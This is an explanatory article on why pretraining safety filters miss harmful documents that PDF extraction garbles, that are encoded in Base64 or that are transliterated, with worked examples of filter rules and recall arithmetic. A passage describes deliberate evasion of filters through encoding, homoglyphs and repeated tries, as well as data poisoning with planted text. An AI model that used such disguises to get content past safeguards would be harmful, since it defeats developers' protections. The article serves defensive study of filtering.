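# How pretraining safety filters handle garbled, encoded and transliterated documents

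## How documents are filtered before a model is trained on them

Pretraining safety filters are programs that remove harmful documents from the text developers use to train large language models. The filters work on plain text, which does not always match the page it came from. Converting a PDF can scramble its words, a file can store its text in a machine encoding, and people often write a language in a script other than its usual one. A filter that catches a document in its ordinary form may miss the same document when it is garbled, encoded or transliterated.

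Pretraining is the first and longest stage in building such a model. Given a stretch of text, the model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually followed more probable. Repeated over trillions of tokens, this process gives the model most of its knowledge of subjects such as chemistry, law or Hindi grammar. Post-training, which comes later, mostly shapes how the model uses that knowledge, including which requests it refuses. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the training text for that model ran to more than 10 trillion tokens and included Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That is too much for people to read, so software selects which documents to keep.

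Much of that software filters for quality rather than safety. A quality filter removes text that a rule or model classifies as unreadable, repetitive or of little use, because such text wastes computing time and tends to make the trained model worse. A safety filter removes text that a rule or model classifies as harmful or dangerous to learn from. Safety filters are needed because pretraining is indiscriminate. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2025) describes models absorbing toxic text and private information along with everything else.

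*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reviews the safeguards developers can add after a model has learned harmful material, and finds weaknesses in each. Carefully worded prompts get round a model's training to refuse, and determined attackers get past the classifiers that screen its answers. A little further training often reverses "unlearning", which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested, for biological threats, whether a model that never learned such material is harder to misuse.

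Many filters for harmful content target abusive, hateful or sexual language, where the offending words usually appear explicitly in the text. Filters for weapons knowledge target facts and procedures, which may be written in the same neutral vocabulary as an ordinary textbook.

### Which developers report safety filtering

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found ten systems, including Claude, GPT-4, Grok-2 and DeepSeek-V3, whose reports mentioned no filtering for harm. The developers may still have filtered their data without reporting it. Shilov and colleagues describe frontier developers as increasingly adopting such filters, and OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (February 2025) mentions filtering to "mitigate potential risks".

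The law has since pushed developers to write more. The EU's AI Act obliges providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the summary includes details about the removal of illegal content. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Five large developers now report some filtering:

- OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra's text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety". Its measures against illegal content "may include" keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files.
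- Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists safety filtering separately from quality filtering, and gives pornographic, violent and child sexual abuse material as examples of what the company filters out. In Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) the same examples follow the words "may also involve".
- In Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, the company reports removing illegal content through "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists "deduplication and classification" without giving the purpose of the classification.
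- Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for its model Muse Spark, lists cleaning, filtering and ratings, with measures "aimed at preventing" the inclusion of illegal content. Elsewhere Meta counts filtering the training data among its safety protections.
- xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5*, which also covers Grok 4.6, contains the same phrase as OpenAI's, word for word: "curated and filtered for quality and safety".

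These statements are weak evidence. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, collects and grades the summaries. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the group objected to wording such as Microsoft's "may use", which leaves open whether the company took the step, and noted that xAI's summary for Grok named no relevant measure under removal of illegal content. The group's running tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, gives GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 5, Muse Spark and Grok 4.5 a C or C+ for transparency and a C or D+ for usefulness. The summaries from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta give no figure for how much harmful text the filters catch and don't mention text that a filter cannot read.

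### From crawl to tokens

Those summaries also don't present the steps as a sequence. OpenAI lists quality filtering, then removal of duplicates, then safety filtering, while Google lists removal of duplicates first and quality filtering last. The order varies between developers, but a common one is crawling, extraction, language identification, quality rules, removal of duplicates, safety filtering and tokenisation. Suppose a PDF manual with instructions for making a toxic agent goes through these steps.

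A crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds, downloads the PDF. Some filtering can happen here, before any program looks at the words. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, RefinedWeb, a large web corpus, left out pages whose addresses were on a banned list. If the manual's website is on such a list, the manual is excluded regardless of the state of its text. Hash-matching on the original file also works regardless of the state of the text, but only for files that somebody has already identified.

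Extraction turns the PDF into plain text. The program may copy the text layer (the characters stored in the file) or use optical character recognition (OCR) to read characters from an image of the page. Later text-based filters receive only this output, so if extraction goes wrong, they run on the wrong text. The developer can correct the mistake later only if it has kept the original file.

The next step is language identification, in which a program labels the text as English, Hindi or another language, often with a confidence score. Many developers keep only the languages they want. Quality rules then check for signs of junk, such as too many symbols, very short sentences or repeated lines. Some developers add a classifier that compares each document with a trusted collection such as Wikipedia.

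These quality classifiers can remove far more text than the safety filters do. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters over samples of English web pages and measured how much of the text naming a person each one removed. Two quality classifiers removed between 11 and 45 per cent, depending on the classifier and the group of people named. Three toxicity classifiers each removed less than 1 per cent, and two word lists removed between 0.4 and 4.2 per cent. The experiment used ordinary web text, so it did not measure the removal rate for garbled documents. But it suggests that when a garbled harmful document is filtered out, a quality filter may well have removed it, for reasons unrelated to harm.

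Deduplication compares documents or passages and discards duplicates. A badly garbled copy of a harmful manual may not resemble the clean copy closely enough to match. Both then reach the safety filter, which may remove the clean copy and keep the garbled one.

The safety filter usually combines a blocklist with a harm classifier. The blocklist contains terms that cause a document to be removed or examined further, and the classifier is a trained model that scores how likely a text is to be harmful. Shilov and colleagues point out that the size of the datasets pushes developers towards keywords, simple rules and small classifiers, which are cheap but imperfect.

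Tokenisation comes last. A program splits the surviving text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each with a number, and the model trains on these numbers. A common word may be a single token, while a misspelt or broken word usually becomes several.

The order of the filters affects any count of their failures. If language identification runs first and rejects a garbled manual as no known language, the manual never reaches the safety filter. If the safety filter runs first, it may miss the manual, but a later quality rule may still remove it. A document must pass every stage to reach the model, so a safety filter's failure rate on garbled text overstates how much of that text ends up in training.

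### Misses and wrongful removals

A safety filter can wrongly keep a harmful document (a miss, or false negative) or wrongly drop a harmless or useful one (a wrongful removal, or false positive). If 1,000 documents in a corpus of 1 million are harmful, a filter that catches 900 of them and drops 1 per cent of the harmless documents makes 100 misses and 9,990 wrongful removals.

| | Removed | Kept |
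|---|---|---|
| Harmful (1,000) | 900 | 100 misses |
| Harmless (999,000) | 9,990 wrongful removals | 989,010 |

Recall is the share of harmful documents that the filter removes, here 900 out of 1,000, or 90 per cent. Precision is the share of removed documents that are harmful, here 900 out of 10,890, or about 8 per cent. The filter correctly keeps 99 per cent of harmless documents, but about eleven in every twelve documents it removes are harmless because harmless documents are so much more common.

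Developers can usually raise recall by lowering the score at which the classifier removes a document, but this reduces precision. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that reached 98 per cent recall at 44 per cent precision and removed over 8 per cent of the training data.

Garbled text complicates recall, because the figure depends on which documents the testers used. Go back to the 1,000 harmful documents and suppose, purely for illustration, that extraction has ruined 50 of them. The filter catches 98 per cent of the 950 clean ones and none of the ruined ones. It therefore catches 931 and misses 69. True recall is 93.1 per cent, but a test on clean documents alone would report 98. In general:

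recall = (1 − d) × recall on clean text + d × recall on damaged text

where d is the damaged share of the harmful documents. In the example the damaged documents make up 5 per cent of the harmful material and 50 of the 69 misses. A test set of clean documents cannot reveal this, and clean test sets are easy to come by: Anthropic, for example, compared its 2025 weapons-data classifiers on documents that language models had written for the purpose.

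Measuring recall on the real corpus is harder. If one document in a thousand is harmful, a random sample of 10,000 contains only about ten harmful documents. People who label the sample from its extracted text will also tend to miss the garbled ones, because they see the same scrambled characters that the filter is given. To identify those documents, they would have to check the original pages.

### Why a filter may be unable to read a document

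Faulty extraction produces damaged text, in which the characters, word boundaries or order differ from those on the source page. In one plain-text conversion of Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, the chart label "Refusal Rate" has become "Re fu sa l R at e", and a heading has become "CBRefusal: AdversarialRobustness". A search for the whole word "refusal" finds neither. In a conversion of Google's training summary, invisible characters replace the spaces and the ticks are missing from the tick boxes, so the answer to whether Google used publicly available datasets reads "Yes No". Normalisation, which converts variant characters and spacings to one standard form before filtering, could restore the spaces but not the ticks.

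Encoding changes a text's form but keeps all of its content, so a decoder can recover the original exactly. Base64, a scheme for sending files through systems that accept only plain characters, turns "poison" into "cG9pc29u". A blocklist that contains "poison" will not match this string unless the pipeline decodes it first.

Transliteration is writing a language in another script, and the resulting text is neither corrupted nor encoded. The Hindi word for poison is ज़हर, and Hindi speakers typing in Latin letters may write "zahar", "zehar" or "zeher", all of which they can read easily. A Hindi blocklist in the usual Devanagari script matches none of these spellings, and a language identifier may not recognise the text as Hindi.

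Text can be garbled, encoded or transliterated by accident or on purpose. Email software routinely encodes attachments in Base64, and a person hiding instructions can use the same scheme. Some disguises are rarely accidental, such as replacing a Latin "a" with the Cyrillic letter that looks identical (a homoglyph). Much of the disguised text on the web is probably meant to get past forum moderators, but people can also plant text for models to learn from. Wang and colleagues cite work in which planted text making up 0.1 per cent of the training data had lasting effects on a model's behaviour.

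A developer can use sampling to estimate how often accidental damage defeats a filter, because the damage occurs independently of the filter. Past rates are a poor guide to deliberate disguise, because someone can try several versions of a document and use the one that gets through. That person also has a reason to keep the text learnable, whereas accidental damage occurs regardless of whether a model can still learn from the text.

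A document that gets past the filter does harm only if the model can learn from it. If every letter in a manual on toxic agents were shuffled at random, the manual would pass any blocklist but teach the model nothing about those agents. The filter would probably catch an intact copy. The risk comes from text that is too broken or unfamiliar for the filter to recognize but still regular enough for the model to learn from.

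There is some reason to expect that a model can learn from text its filter misses. The filter is typically small, uses little compute and judges each document on its own. The model is much larger, and its trillions of training tokens may include enough Base64 or Latin-script Hindi for it to learn the pattern. Shilov and colleagues add that larger models learn more from fewer examples, so even a small amount of missed material could matter. However, damage often destroys the details that make a document dangerous. If extraction merges the columns of a table, a manual may keep every chemical name but no longer show which quantity belongs to which chemical. A blocklist would still catch that version, although a model could learn little from it.

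## How PDF extraction damages text

A PDF file stores instructions for drawing pages, such as "put this glyph here" (a glyph is a letter shape) or "paint an image". Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025), which describes how the company built a training corpus from PDFs, contrasts this with HTML, the language of web pages, which labels headings, paragraphs and tables. A PDF page can look perfect on screen even though nothing in the file marks where a word ends or which column comes first. *pdfPapers* (2021), which describes tools for finding phrases in scientific papers, points out that extraction software has to infer this structure. Wrong guesses and missing information both damage the extracted text.

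### Types of damage

Suppose a page contains the sentence "The efficient filter removed 40 μg of dust from the office air."

A PDF font numbers its glyphs, and the drawing commands use those numbers. To recover the characters, an extractor needs a table that gives the character for each number. These tables can be absent, incorrect or deliberately obfuscated, according to Evdokimov, Ivanov and colleagues (2026), in *Closing Cost-Quality Gap in Document VLMs*, a study of mostly Russian documents. Without a table, some extractors treat the glyph number as a character code. In many common fonts the numbers for ordinary letters run 29 below the standard codes, so the sentence begins:

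> 7KH HIILFLHQW ILOWHU UHPRYHG

The apparent spaces here are invisible control codes. The text doesn't match any list of English words, but the substitution is regular, like a simple cipher, so a model could in principle learn to read it. Other files use different glyph numbering, so each document has its own cipher.

Typesetters often join "fi" or "ffi" into a single glyph, a ligature. If the table has no entry for that glyph, all of its letters disappear together. Greek letters, which often come from a separate symbol font, can disappear in the same way:

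> The e cient lter removed 40 g of dust from the o ce air.

PDF extraction has turned micrograms into grams by dropping the μ, an error of a factor of a million. It can also drop ligatures, which are letter pairs that a font joins into one shape. Chemistry texts are particularly exposed because names such as "fluoride" and "sulfide" contain these pairs. Some extractors instead output the ligature as one special character, so the word looks right but fails to match a blocklist. Normalisation repairs these special characters but doesn't restore dropped letters.

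Word boundaries are another weak point. Many PDFs store no space characters, and the extractor infers spaces from the gaps between glyphs. A heading with widely spaced letters may come out like this:

> T h e e f f i c i e n t f i l t e r

Hyphens at the ends of lines cause a milder version. If extraction replaces the hyphen with a space, the word stays split, as *pdfPapers* notes:

> The effi cient filter removed 40 μg of dust from the of fice air.

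*Climbing the Ladder* (2026), which describes a corpus of Sicilian text, reports zero-width spaces inside words in some issues of the journal *Arba Sicula*. The word "filter" with one of these characters inside it would look intact on screen, but a search for it would fail. The project detected the characters from the positions of the glyphs and removed them. Hugging Face found PDFs with an odd sequence of tabs and other spacing characters in place of an ordinary space, and could not work out why.

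Columns go wrong when the extractor reads straight across the page. If the neighbouring column contains "Lunch is at noon in the garden behind the hall", the result may be:

> The efficient filter Lunch is at noon removed 40 μg of dust in the garden from the office air. behind the hall.

When PDF extraction interleaves the columns of a page, each word is still correct. A blocklist of single words still works, but phrases that run across a line break no longer match, and a harm classifier receives text that mixes two subjects. Checks for garbled characters don't catch this. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil language model, found interleaved columns in three of ten OCR documents that had passed a garble score.

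Tables lose the link between a value and its label. A table of dust removed in two rooms might come out column by column:

> Room office kitchen Dust removed 40 μg 15 μg

When extraction separates a table's row labels from its values, a reader can still match them if there are only two of each. In a table of twenty rows with one empty cell, every value after the gap may attach to the wrong row. Hugging Face found that its extracted tables often had misaligned columns or missing headers. Deleting all tables gave the best benchmark scores, but only two of the benchmark tasks required understanding tables, so the company chose to clean up the problematic tables instead.

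Scanned documents bring errors from older software. Digitisation projects often run OCR on a scan and store the result as invisible text in the same file, so that people can search it. An extractor may copy this old text layer even when the image is sharp enough for a modern program to read correctly:

> Tbe efficicnt filter rernoved 40 pg of dust from tbe office air.

When extraction turns the μ in "μg" into a p, micrograms become picograms and the amount is a million times too small. Evdokimov and colleagues warn that an invisible OCR layer is hard to detect because it has the same structure as a genuine text layer. In the scanned issues of *Arba Sicula*, the old text layer has no accents on any vowel.

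Finally, the crawler may not have saved the whole file:

> The efficient filter removed 40 μg of

Common Crawl kept only the first megabyte of each file until April 2025, when it raised the limit to five megabytes. HTML pages rarely reach one megabyte, but PDFs with images and embedded fonts often do. According to Hugging Face, one crawl from 2023 truncated 25.6 per cent of its PDFs and about 2 per cent of its HTML files. The index that locates a PDF's contents is normally at the end of the file, so truncation can make even the surviving pages hard to recover.

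### Three ways to extract the text

Hugging Face divides extraction tools into three groups:

| Method | How it works | Speed | Typical problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct parsing | Reads the text layer and infers structure from font sizes and gaps | Over 10 pages a second on one processor core | Fails on scans; struggles with columns, tables and formulas |
| Layout pipeline | A small model finds the blocks on the page, and the program fits the text layer into them | Under 1 page a second on one core | Fragmented words, wrong reading order |
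| Vision-model OCR | A model transcribes an image of the page | About 5 pages a second on an H100, a data-centre chip | Invented text, repetition loops |

Direct parsing and layout pipelines both copy characters from the PDF's text layer, so a broken character table or a poor old OCR layer damages their output equally. A vision model works from the page image, so it can recover ligatures, ignore invisible characters and replace the old OCR text with a better reading.

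OCR's own errors are harder to spot. Hugging Face found that RolmOCR, the vision model it used, sometimes produced fluent prose from blank pages or pages of pictures. From one blank page with decorative handwriting, it generated three paragraphs about networks and modern society. This happened on roughly one page in a thousand, and the OCR route handled 318 million documents, so the total was at least several hundred thousand pages. The invented passages all started with the same characters, so Hugging Face searched for that opening, had a second vision model check whether each matching page was really blank or pictorial, and dropped the confirmed cases. This search cannot find invented names or numbers in the middle of a real page, which Hugging Face warns that vision models also produce.

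Vision models can also get stuck repeating text. RolmOCR sometimes did this until it reached its 8,192-token limit. Hugging Face added a check that stopped generation when lines, words or characters repeated, which also raised the speed from 4.1 to 5.17 pages a second.

A direct parser's errors are often visible in the text, so a quality filter may detect a string like "7KH HIILFLHQW". It cannot detect a wrong but plausible quantity written by a vision model. Because the vision model's text is still readable, a safety filter will usually flag a harmful document transcribed this way if it would have flagged the original.

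### Two large PDF corpora

PDFs make up only about 0.6 per cent of the files in recent Common Crawl snapshots, but they tend to be long and dense, and Hugging Face extracted more than 3 trillion tokens from them. Its account is dated 6 January 2025 but is probably from January 2026, because it describes tests run in May 2025 and cites a paper from December 2025.

Hugging Face tried to download complete copies of 303 million PDFs that Common Crawl had truncated, and recovered 137 million usable ones. It added the PDFs that Common Crawl had saved whole and removed exact duplicates and corrupted files, which left 1.29 billion. Running vision-model OCR on all of them would have cost too much, so Hugging Face trained a small classifier to pick out the PDFs that needed it. The classifier used features from eight random pages of each document. Hugging Face sent the remaining PDFs to Docling, a layout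 pipeline.

On a held-out test set, this classifier reached an F1 of 0.71 for documents needing OCR. F1 combines precision and recall into a score from 0 to 1. If the two were equal here, the classifier would miss 29 per cent of the documents that needed OCR. Hugging Face then lowered the decision threshold to catch more of them, as far as its budget allowed. The score is based on only about 45 positive examples, because the test set was a fifth of 1,620 labelled PDFs, of which 227 needed OCR. When the classifier misses a scan, Docling gets only the old OCR layer or no text at all.

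Estimates of how many PDFs need OCR also depend on the definition. Hugging Face labelled 14 per cent of its sample as needing it. Turski, Stanisławek and colleagues (2023) labelled 967 PDFs by hand for the earlier *CCpdf* project and put the share at 51 per cent: 18.1 per cent were scans, and 33.2 per cent were digital files that still required OCR. The samples differ, but *CCpdf*'s broader definition probably explains much of the gap, since a digital file can contain some of its text inside images. Copying the text layer of such a file gives clean text, with no sign to a filter that parts are missing.

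Hugging Face also tested a filter for extraction damage. It had a large language model score about 300,000 samples from 0 (any garbage text) to 3 (clean), then trained a smaller model to imitate the scores. A cut-off of 2.5 would have removed 64.2 per cent of documents. This high share is consistent with the strict scale, on which a few stray spaces inside words lower the score to 2. But test models trained on the remaining documents did barely better than models trained on all of them, and the company did not adopt the filter. A developer that chooses filters by benchmark scores may therefore have little reason to remove damaged text.

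For English, Hugging Face did adopt a light spam filter that also targets text too garbled to read. The filter removed 13.8 per cent of the documents that reached it. Hugging Face describes no filter for harmful content. The only personal data it removes are IP addresses and email addresses, and even this depends on intact text, because a pattern that finds "name@example.com" may not match "name @ example . com".

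According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI collected 238 million PDFs for its open model OLMo 3, using its own crawler aimed mainly at academic sites. It extracted the text with a vision model, olmOCR, and used a direct parser, pdftotext, for pages where olmOCR failed. The institute discarded any document that needed this fallback on more than one page in 250. That rule should exclude many of the files that are hardest to extract, whether or not their content is harmful.

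After extraction, 160 million documents remained. Removing near-duplicates left 156 million, a filter for personal data left 148 million, and simple quality rules left 108 million. The quality rules dropped documents that were more than 30 per cent tables or more than 20 per cent numbers. PDFs supplied 13.6 per cent of the tokens in the main training mix, so errors in them could affect a good deal of the training data.

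The PDF steps include no filter for dangerous knowledge, and the closest thing to a safety filter is the one for personal data. One language model looked for sensitive details on the first page, a smaller one identified the type of document from its first 5,000 characters, and rules based on both results determined whether the document was kept. This approach suits bank statements and medical forms, which usually show what they are at the top, but it would work less well for a long manual with sensitive material in an appendix.

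Using olmOCR throughout avoids most problems with text layers but not those of vision models. Ai2's release notes for olmOCR 0.3.0, from August 2025, list a fix for invented text on blank documents. The OLMo 3 corpus used earlier versions, 0.1.49 to 0.1.53, so some invented pages may have entered it, though *Olmo 3* does not estimate how many.

### How much text is damaged

The most careful count of corrupted words comes from Polish texts published between 1800 and 1918. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, assembled 3.1 billion words from these texts, nearly all of them OCR text from the Internet Archive. A program flagged words with any of four signs of corruption: a symbol inside the word, a digit attached to a letter, a capital after a lower-case letter, or four or more letters without a vowel. It flagged 1.83 per cent of the words. It also flagged 0.26 per cent of the words in a clean collection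 of transcribed literature, where the flags should mostly be false alarms. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives an estimate that 1.57 per cent of the words in the OCR collection are corrupted.

Damage varied between documents. The median scanned document had 1.59 per cent of its words flagged and the worst had 20.89 per cent, both before subtracting false alarms. These figures are for text that Kocur had already cleaned, partly by dropping lines in which too few words were alphabetic, so the raw OCR was worse.

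The program could not detect scrambled layout, so Kocur also read twenty passages of about 400 characters. Eleven were legible enough to correct. In those, 0.68 per cent of characters and 4.71 per cent of words were wrong. The rate for words was higher partly because a single misplaced space damages two words. The other nine passages could not be corrected. Some had columns interleaved line by line, and others broke off in the middle of a word or contained a fragment of a neighbouring article.

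Nine out of twenty is a rough figure, because one person judged the passages without the page images, and they came from only twelve documents. The corpus is also mostly periodicals, which often have narrow columns, so modern manuals and reports may be less damaged. Still, the hand reading suggests that counting odd-looking words misses the more destructive kind of damage.

For a blocklist, the pattern of errors matters as much as the rate. If 4.71 per cent of words are wrong and the errors fall at random, a term that appears three times will be wrong every time in only about one case in 10,000, so scattered OCR errors may cause few misses in long documents even at a fairly high rate. But a missing ligature can damage a term at every occurrence, so one bad character table can make the blocklist miss an entire manual.

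Evdokimov and colleagues checked the text layers of about 300,000 PDFs from Common Crawl, mostly in Russian with some in Belarusian, Ukrainian and Kazakh. They ran their own OCR on an image of each page and kept the page if the result matched the text layer closely enough. About 40 per cent of pages passed. They attribute the failures to malformed text layers and to scans with poor embedded OCR.

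That doesn't mean 60 per cent of the text was unreadable. The researchers wanted clean training material and could set a strict threshold, and their OCR must have caused some of the disagreements. The figure also combines two kinds of fault without giving the share of each. But the check also missed some damage. The team later generated questions from the accepted pages and discarded the questions that other models could not answer consistently. Most of the discarded questions traced back to text-layer problems, particularly in tables and forms, where the words can be right but in the wrong positions.

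None of these projects measured how often a safety filter missed a harmful document because of the damage. The damage rates they report show that damaged text is common in some collections, but its effect on a filter's recall is still an inference.

### When the filter and the model read different text

A developer may extract the same PDF more than once. An early extraction that takes little compute is enough to decide which files to keep, and a better one later supplies the training text. If the safety filter runs only on the first version, it classifies text that the model is never trained on.

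If a blocklist contained the word "filter", it would miss the example page, because direct parsing gives "lter". A vision model would then transcribe the page correctly, and the language model would train on "filter". With a single extraction, the language model would train on the same damaged text that the blocklist checked.

OLMo 3's pipeline ran two of its filters on different text from the text the model trained on. Where a PDF contained digital text, the pipeline used it to check that the document was in English and not stuffed with spam keywords, but the model trained on the later olmOCR output. A second round of quality rules checked again for non-English documents, which limits the effect of the mismatch on language filtering. This is evidence that the mismatch occurs in real pipelines, but not that it let harmful documents through, because neither filter screened for harm.

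As extraction tools improve, developers may re-extract their worst files long after a corpus is finished. The *Agaram 2.5B* project, for instance, used a new OCR service to re-read 358 damaged Tamil books. If a developer replaces the text but keeps the old filtering decisions, documents that were once too garbled for the filter to recognise become readable without being filtered again.

Training on page images widens the gap between what a safety filter reads and what the model sees. Evdokimov and colleagues generated questions and answers from the text layer, then replaced the text with page images to train their model. They were fine-tuning on business documents, but a developer could pretrain on page images in the same way. A filter that reads only the text layer would then miss words inside pictures, and would read "7KH" where the model sees "The". Hidden text could also trigger the filter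 and cause it to wrongly remove a document whose page images are harmless.

Running the safety filter again on the final text solves this problem for text models but requires another pass over the corpus. For page images, the filter has to process the images themselves or a fresh OCR transcript. Evdokimov and colleagues selected clean pages by comparing the text layer with OCR output, and the same comparison could help here. Where the two disagree strongly, a filter run only on the text layer has probably not checked what the page shows.

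## What language and quality filters do to damaged text

When language and quality filters run before the safety filter, any harmful manual they drop never reaches the harm check. They therefore act as an unplanned safety filter, although they do not check for harm themselves.

In the earlier example, extraction ruined 50 of 1,000 harmful documents and the safety filter caught none of the 50. If the quality rules drop 40 of them, only ten end up in the training data. In general:

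damaged harmful documents that reach the model = D × q × m

where D is the number of damaged harmful documents, q is the share that pass the language and quality filters, and m is the share of those survivors that the safety filter misses. Quality rules help most if the damage that defeats a safety filter also tends to break one of the rules. That is true of some kinds of damage and not others.

Some developers run a safety filter first. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) describes DeepMind's pipeline for Gopher, which removed sexually explicit pages at the start and applied quality rules later. The order does not change which documents survive if each filter checks documents one at a time.

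### The rules and their thresholds

Gopher's rules have become standard. *FLUX* (2026) describes a more recent pipeline with the same limits for word length, letters and stop words. The Allen Institute's Dolma 3, the corpus behind OLMo 3, was filtered with similar rules and a minimum language score. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) gives that minimum as 0.65.

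| Check | The pipeline removes a document if |
|---|---|
| Length | it has fewer than 50 or more than 100,000 words |
| Mean word length | the mean is below 3 or above 10 characters |
| Alphabetic words | fewer than 80 per cent of words contain a letter |
| Stop words | it contains fewer than two of *the, be, to, of, and, that, have, with* |
| Symbols | it has more than one hash sign, or more than one ellipsis, per ten words |
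| Repeated lines | more than 30 per cent of its lines are duplicates |
| Repeated phrases | its commonest word pair fills over 20 per cent of the text, or duplicate ten-word sequences fill over 10 per cent |
| Language (Dolma 3) | its English score is not above 0.65 |

Stop words are very common words such as "the". *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a multilingual corpus from Hugging Face, explains that their absence helps to identify gibberish and documents with the wrong language label. A text that contains them may still be poor. For languages other than English, Hugging Face built its stop-word lists from the most frequent words in reference texts.

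The language score usually comes from fastText, a small, fast classifier. It averages learned vectors for the words and word fragments in a text, then outputs a score between 0 and 1 for each language. The Allen Institute tested fastText on spoken and written English from nine countries, and *Dolma* (2024) reports that every document passed at a threshold of 0.5 and most passed at 0.9. This suggests that a text needs fairly heavy damage before its score drops below 0.65, although the test included no damaged text.

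Small differences between versions of the rules can determine whether a document is kept. According to *DeGenTWeb* (2026), a study of machine-generated websites, the Allen Institute's earlier Dolma rules use the median word length instead of the mean. If one "word" in ten is a 60-character line with its spaces missing, and the other words average five characters, the mean is 10.5 and Gopher's rule removes the document. The median is still about five, so the Dolma version keeps it.

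### One paragraph damaged in four ways

The following paragraph has 64 words and passes all of Gopher's rules:

> The baker mixes the flour with warm water and leaves the dough to rest for an hour. The yeast feeds on the sugar and fills the dough with small bubbles of gas. A hot oven then sets the crust, so the loaf keeps the shape of the tin. Bread that cools on a rack stays crisp, and the crumb is easy to slice.

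Extraction might space its letters apart:

> T h e b a k e r m i x e s t h e f l o u r

It might lose the spaces within each sentence:

> Thebakermixestheflourwithwarmwaterandleavesthedoughtorestforanhour.

OCR might mistake every "h" for a "b":

> Tbe baker mixes tbe flour witb warm water and leaves tbe dougb to rest for an bour.

Or the page might have two columns, with the first two sentences on the left and the last two on the right, and the extractor might read straight across:

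> The baker mixes the flour with A hot oven then sets the crust, warm water and leaves the dough so that the loaf keeps the shape

The main rules give these results, counting anything between two spaces as a word:

| | Original | Spaced apart | Run together | "h" read as "b" | Columns interleaved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 64 | 245 | 4 | 64 | 64 |
| Mean word length | 3.8 | 1.0 | 61 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
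| Words with a letter | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Listed stop words present | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Result | Kept | Removed | Removed | Kept | Kept |

When the letters are spaced apart, the text breaks the Gopher rules for mean word length and stop words. It would also break a rule in *FLUX* that limits whitespace to 25 per cent of the text, since whitespace makes up half of it. The run-together version breaks the same two Gopher rules, and it has only four "words", below the minimum of 50.

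A document can fail the filter when only part of it is damaged. In a text whose words average five characters, putting spaces between the letters of just over a sixth of the words lowers the mean word length below three. A manual with only its headings spaced out this way would normally pass, even if the headings contain blocklisted terms.

When OCR reads "h" as "b", 21 of the 64 words are wrong, but the paragraph still passes. Swapping one letter for another doesn't change word lengths, and the stop words "and", "to" and "of" remain because they contain no "h". Kocur's four signs of corruption in Polish text, such as a digit attached to a letter, wouldn't flag any of the wrong words either. A blocklist containing "dough" would miss this text because the word now reads "dougb".

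A dictionary check would catch these errors. *Matina* (Hosseinbeigi, Taherinezhad et al., 2025) describes a Persian corpus whose filters include a check for words outside a known vocabulary. However, a dictionary may also lack unusual chemical names, dialect words and old spellings.

Interleaving the columns changes only the order of the words. Rules that count words, letters or stop words therefore give the same result, and word order has little effect on fastText's result either. The repetition rules check for recurring sequences of words, which interleaving doesn't usually create. So the paragraph passes, although a reader could no longer follow it as written.

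### Perplexity filtering

A perplexity filter does take account of order. It uses a language model, usually a small one, to calculate how predictable a text is. If the model gives a token the probability p, that token costs −log₂ p bits, and:

perplexity = 2^(total bits ÷ number of tokens)

Suppose the model gives four tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Encoding them takes 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits, an average of 2, so the perplexity is 4. If an OCR error replaces the last token with one of probability 1/1,024, that token takes 10 bits, the average rises to 4 bits and the perplexity rises to 16. A developer can then remove documents whose perplexity exceeds a chosen limit.

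This could catch both of the damaged versions that Gopher's rules keep. "Tbe dougb" is improbable, and so is "with A hot oven" after "mixes the flour". But in interleaved columns, the surprising tokens come mainly where one line joins the next, and the ordinary words in between lower the average surprise.

Perplexity scores are hard to compare across languages. *Institutional Books* (2026), which describes a pipeline for cleaning digitised books, notes that they depend on how the tokeniser divides each script. The project instead divides the model's total prediction loss, measured in bits, by the number of bytes in the text. It also scores each paragraph separately, which is useful because its OCR is good overall but often poor in tables and marginal notes, and an average over a whole book could hide those errors.

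Low-quality text can still have low perplexity. *Scaling Language Models* gives the example of repetitive text, which is easy for a model to predict once it has seen the same line several times. DeepMind used simple rules instead of model scores to filter documents, partly for this reason and partly because scoring every document with a model takes a lot of compute and can introduce bias.

File format can distort a perplexity score. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a perplexity filter on pages of machine-generated nonsense. In one set, 68.1 per cent of pages passed with their HTML tags left in, because tags are very predictable, but only 1.2 per cent passed once the tags were removed. This is good evidence that perplexity can detect normal words in a nonsensical order. However, the published pipelines that the researchers reproduced have no such filter.

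### The Agaram project's garble score

Few projects have had people read a filter's decisions to check whether it catches damaged text. The Tamil model *Agaram 2.5B*'s developers did so after bad experiences with earlier filters. One of those filters compared words with a lexicon, and people reviewed 194 of its decisions. Of the 41 passages that one of its rules had rejected, 37 were usable Tamil. According to *Agaram 2.5B*, the rule had looked safe because the developers had measured only how rarely it flagged clean text. A low false-alarm rate does not guarantee high precision, and this is also true of safety filters.

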